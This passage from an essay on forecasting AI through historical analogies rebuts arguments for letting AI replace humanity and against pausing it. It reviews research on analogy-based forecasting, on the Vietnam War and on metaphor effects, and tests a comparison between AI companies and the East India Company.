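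People who came to care about strangers as well as their own tribe did not gain a reason to let the tribe die. Caring about AI systems likewise adds to the beings who matter, and eight billion people still have a strong interest in staying alive. Later generations' gladness to exist doesn't justify the change that produced them either. Almost nobody alive today would exist if farming had never spread, and they could be glad to exist however badly farmers had treated hunter-gatherers. The moral case for letting AI replace humanity also assumes that AI systems have experiences or interests that matter, because otherwise a world without humans might contain nobody who could be glad.

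The policy claim is that pausing AI would be like pausing electricity in 1880. Barnett cites simple growth models in which AI that can replace human labour raises economic growth about tenfold. If these models are right, AI would be responsible for most improvements in living standards, so stopping it would be almost like stopping technology altogether.

If he is right about growth, a pause could do extreme harm. But electricity in 1880 had no serious chance of killing everyone, so pausing it would have slowed growth without the main benefit of pausing AI, which is reducing that risk. A society can also make up lost growth later, though this doesn't help the people who die in the meantime. If pausing becomes more harmful as the economy comes to depend on AI, that is a reason to do any pausing early.

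Hanson has a stronger case against pausing. He argues that regions that blocked big changes have on average done badly, that authorities who block a change rarely choose to allow it later, and that the powers needed to enforce a global pause would be frightening. The last two points are serious problems for any such plan. The regional record is less useful when the danger is extinction, because it can show what regions lost by being cautious but not whether caution would have prevented extinction. If a country refuses a technology that could kill everyone and its neighbours adopt it, either everyone dies or the neighbours get richer and the refusal looks like a mistake.

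## How well do historical analogies predict, and how can one be tested?

People who forecast AI from history rarely check how often such forecasts come true. It is too early to do this for advanced AI, but researchers have tested predictions by analogy on disputes whose outcomes they already knew, and historians have studied governments that went to war partly because of a historical analogy.

### An experiment with eight conflicts

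Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, suspected that people stop looking for analogies once they find one that supports the forecast they already had. One of their examples is an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved by comparing the site with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Two researchers pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

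*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) tests a more disciplined procedure, and its 2004 draft sets out the steps.

1. An administrator writes a short description of the situation and, where possible, a list of possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five.
3. Each expert describes as many analogies as possible, without yet considering how similar they are.
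4. The expert lists similarities and differences, rates each analogy's similarity from 0 to 10, and picks the outcome on the list that is closest to what happened in that case.
5. The administrator applies a fixed rule, such as forecasting the outcome of whichever analogy the expert rated most similar.

The experts therefore supply the information, but the rule makes the forecast.

Green and Armstrong tried this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover bid and a threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam. They disguised the conflicts where necessary and discarded answers from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had three to six possible outcomes.

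| How the forecast was made | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after they had listed analogies | 42% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

If the procedure were no better than unaided judgement, an advantage this large would arise by luck about 4% of the time. The fixed rule also seems to have helped. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right a quarter of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

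The 60% figure is much less certain, because it comes from only 23 forecasts. Even if those were independent, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way. Experts who could recall several cases from their own lives may also have known more, so asking everyone for more analogies might not help. When Green and Armstrong tried four ways of combining all the analogies, accuracy fell to about 40%. Accuracy also varied widely between conflicts. Structured analogies were right 92% of the time about the dam but 8% about the takeover, and they did worse than unaided judgement on the nurses' dispute.

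*Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, a companion paper by Green and Armstrong (2004), finds that experts' unaided forecasts were only slightly better than novices'. Advising people to imagine themselves in each party's position didn't help. In Green and Armstrong's *Role thinking*, experts who did this were right 31% of the time. The most accurate forecasts came from having students act out the conflicts with one another. Green (2003), in *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, reports that 62% of the forecasts from these simulations were correct, compared with 45% for structured analogies. Someone who wants to know how governments would react to an AI emergency might learn more from a role-playing exercise than from historical analogies.

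These percentages don't apply to forecasts about advanced AI. Takeover bids resemble one another, and many people have lived through one. Nobody has first-hand experience of the arrival of farming, and people disagree about which possible outcomes to list for AI. The experiment was also about decisions by a few identifiable parties, whereas the transitions in this history involved millions of people over decades or millennia.

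Analogies are most useful when there are many similar cases to count. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a team designing a school curriculum, whose members predicted that they would need 18 to 30 months to prepare a proposal. He then asked an experienced colleague about similar projects. The colleague recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Someone estimating how long a hospital will take to install an AI system can look for similar records, but there are none for estimating whether people will lose control of AI.

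### Korea, Munich and Dien Bien Phu

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) argues that American officials used historical analogies to reach their decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965, and not only to justify decisions they had already made, as a sceptic could say. He draws on declassified documents and interviews with senior officials. He argues that they used analogies to work out what kind of situation they faced, how much was at stake and what to do, and then to judge whether each option would succeed, whether it was morally right and how dangerous it was.

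Three past cases mattered most:

- Korea: American troops had saved South Korea after the North invaded in 1950, but China joined the war when they advanced far into the North. This suggested that the United States could save South Vietnam if it didn't go too far.
- Munich: Britain and France had let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938 and had to fight him anyway. This suggested that giving way now would mean a bigger war later.
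- Dien Bien Phu: Vietnamese forces had defeated a French garrison there in 1954 and driven France out. This suggested that the Americans would lose too.

The Munich analogy could justify going to war, but it offered little guidance on how to fight. The Korean analogy better fits President Johnson's decision to bomb the North gradually and send troops to the South rather than attack the North with full force. This match is Khong's best evidence that the analogies helped shape the decision and weren't only used to justify it, though officials had other reasons to fear Chinese intervention. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) also argues that the Korean example helps explain both the intervention and the military options. It adds that by 1968 nobody could explain the strategy to the incoming defence secretary, Clark Clifford.

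A Rockefeller Foundation essay on AI metaphors reverses Khong's account, describing Korea as the quagmire that opponents of escalation wanted to avoid. Khong's account has much better evidence, but the Korean War could support either lesson, since American troops saved the South and then spent two years in a bloody stalemate.

George Ball, a senior State Department official, used the French defeat to warn Johnson against escalating. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo on whether this comparison was useful. He pointed out that France had been a colonial power with an unstable government and a public tired of the war, while the United States was helping an independent country. These differences were real but had little bearing on whether a foreign army could outlast its opponents in Vietnam, and the American public eventually tired of the war too.

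Leaders also tend to use the cases they know best. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, lists reasons that the political scientist Robert Jervis gave for this, including personal experience and a habit of thinking about the last war. Anthony Eden, who had been Britain's foreign secretary in the 1930s, compared Egypt's President Nasser with Hitler when he asked for American support over the Suez Canal in 1956. After the September 2001 attacks, three members of the American government drew different lessons from Vietnam. President Bush worried about losing the public's trust, Colin Powell about having no coherent plan, and Donald Rumsfeld about pausing the bombing. Mumford thinks politicians since 2001 have increasingly chosen analogies to justify an ideology rather than to help them decide.

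### Listing likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught American officials how to use history, proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The remedy's main steps are roughly as follows.

1. Sort beliefs about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what people merely presume.
2. For each past case that comes to mind, list its likenesses to the present and its differences from it.
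3. Trace the history of the problem itself back to its beginning, because this often shows what people are really worried about.
4. Test the presumptions by asking how much one would bet on them, and what new facts would change one's mind.

The question about new facts came from Russell Alexander, a doctor who advised the American government on swine flu in 1976. A soldier had died of it at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. Alexander asked his fellow advisers what evidence would make them reconsider vaccinating the whole country, and got no clear answer. The pandemic never came, but the government vaccinated more than 40 million people before stopping in December because some had developed a rare form of paralysis. If officials had agreed in the spring that a summer without further outbreaks would count against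 the comparison with 1918, they could have stored the vaccine and waited.

Neustadt and May support their method with case studies, many of which they chose because the decisions went badly. That is weaker evidence than a trial like Green and Armstrong's. Bundy's memo also shows that a list of differences can give false reassurance if nobody asks which ones affect the conclusion.

### Do comparisons change minds?

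An analogy that predicts badly could still matter if it changes what people want done about AI. In experiments published in 2011, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had participants read a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Some read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and others that it was a virus infecting it, with the same crime figures. Those who read about a beast were more likely than those who read about a virus to want tougher policing and punishment, and less likely to want social reform. Few thought that the metaphor had influenced them.

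Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four follow-up experiments, published in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor and, in two of the experiments, also asked people for their views before they read anything. They found no difference between the effects of the beast and virus metaphors. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study, and reported finding the effect again with updated materials. A single metaphor may sometimes sway people, but the effect is too unreliable to assume that calling AI a "new printing press" will change anyone's political views.

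Surveys show that people's metaphors for AI correlate with their attitudes to it. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11,790 answers from Americans who were asked between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers sorted the answers into 20 common metaphors, such as a tool, a brain, a god and a thief, and used language models to score how human, warm and competent each answer made AI sound. Human-likeness rose by 34% over the period and warmth by 41%. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for 21% of the variation in people's trust in AI and 18% in their willingness to use it.

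This doesn't show that the metaphors caused the trust, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. The survey also had no questions about history, so it provides little evidence about whether people find a comparison with the Industrial Revolution persuasive.

Comparisons probably have more influence in court, where judges have to fit new things into existing categories. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives an example from Matthijs Maas, who compiled the 55 analogies for AI. American law protects websites from liability for illegal content that comes entirely from other people. If judges decide that a chatbot is like a search engine, its maker is probably protected, but if they decide that it helps create the content, its maker could be liable.

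### Evidence or prior belief?

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely disputes about the history of technology. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. The two camps give different answers to three questions that, in Fisher and Severini's view, science can't settle:

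- Can anything non-biological be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- Over what length of time can anyone sensibly predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, for example, have argued for years over whether technological progress is exponential or follows an S-curve. The simplest S-curve grows according to

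dy/dt = ry(1 − y/K)

Here y is the level of technology, r is its initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When y is 1% of K, it grows at 99% of the exponential rate, and at 10% of K it grows at 90% of that rate. Someone looking at early data can therefore hardly tell a logistic curve from an exponential one, and their forecast depends on whether they already believed in a ceiling.

Both kinds of curve have produced bad forecasts. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected it to level off at about 72% of people, although he warned that this wasn't a rigorous prediction. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at around 92%.

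Fisher and Severini are right that people often reach their conclusion before they look at the history, but they understate what evidence can do. An AI system that can do a job will affect wages whether or not philosophers agree that it is intelligent. Whether innovation is speeding up can also be partly measured. Economists they cite found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and people can check their expectations about AI every few months against METR's time horizons and the Census figures on adoption.

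Whether an analogy is evidence depends on how someone found it. Suppose one person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will transform society within 20 years, and another thinks there is a 60% chance. If both learn something that is twice as likely to be true if this will happen as if it won't, they should raise their estimates to about 18% and 75%. But if each searches history until a suitable case turns up, they would probably have found one whatever the truth was, so neither has a reason to change their estimate. Khong's officials had the same problem, since both sides could find a war that supported their position.

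### A test for historical comparisons

The following test combines Hesse and Bartha's requirement of a causal connection with Alexander's question.

1. Name the inferred feature.
2. State the causal link that produced it in the source case.
3. Look for cases where the link failed.
4. List the disanalogies that bear on it.
5. Say what observation would count against it.

The claim that "AI companies are like the chartered trading companies" is a useful test case because it sounds informative but could mean several things. It could mean that AI companies will lose control of their agents, need government rescues, or end up governing people.

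**The inferred feature.** The last of these, stated more exactly, is that AI companies will gain powers of government that states can't take back for decades. The English East India Company began collecting Bengal's taxes in 1765, and the British Crown did not take over its territories until 1858.

In Bengal, rivals for the throne needed the East India Company's soldiers and gave it money and privileges in return, which it used to hire more soldiers. Its charter and fleet alone would not have given it this power. The proposed causal link is therefore that a company gains power when rulers depend on it for something vital, and that it uses each concession to make them more dependent. For AI, the vital service could be running a country's tax system or defending its computer networks.

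**Cases where it failed.** Chartered companies often traded for decades without ruling anybody.

| Company and place | Position of local rulers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English East India Company in Bengal, from 1757 | Rivals needed its army | It became the ruler |
| The same company against the Mughal Empire, 1686–90 | Strong and united | It lost a war and paid a fine |
| Dutch East India Company in Java | Rivals sought its military help | It gradually took control |
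| The same company in Japan, from 1641 | Strong and united | The shogunate confined it to a small island at Nagasaki |
| Levant Company in the Ottoman Empire | Strong, with other European traders to choose from | It only traded |

The Dutch company had the same directors and charter in Java as in Japan, so the different outcomes must be due mainly to the places. This supports the causal link, but it also means that a company's wealth and ambition are poor predictors of whether it will become a government. These are only a few cases that fit the pattern neatly, and a proper test would include every chartered company.

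**Disanalogies that bear on it.** Three differences matter here:

- Force: the trading companies had armies and permission to use them. AI companies don't, so they would have to rely on dependence alone.
- Distance: London was months away from Bengal, but the American government can send inspectors to an American AI company tomorrow. A country that rents its AI from abroad can't easily do that, so it is in a position more like Bengal's.
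- Competition: a government can threaten to change suppliers as long as several companies offer similar systems and it has kept enough skilled staff to make the switch.

The comparison is therefore a poor forecast for the United States, but a more serious warning for smaller countries that hand vital services to one foreign company.

If the comparison with Bengal is right, governments that depend heavily on one AI company should concede more and more to it. It would count against the comparison if, by 2032, most such governments had imposed and enforced rules that cost their supplier a lot of money, or had replaced it within a year without serious disruption. Obedience to cheap or voluntary rules, like those in the White House accord, wouldn't count. If governments with several suppliers and capable staff of their own conceded just as much, AI companies might still be gaining power, but dependence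 wouldn't explain it and Bengal would be the wrong precedent.
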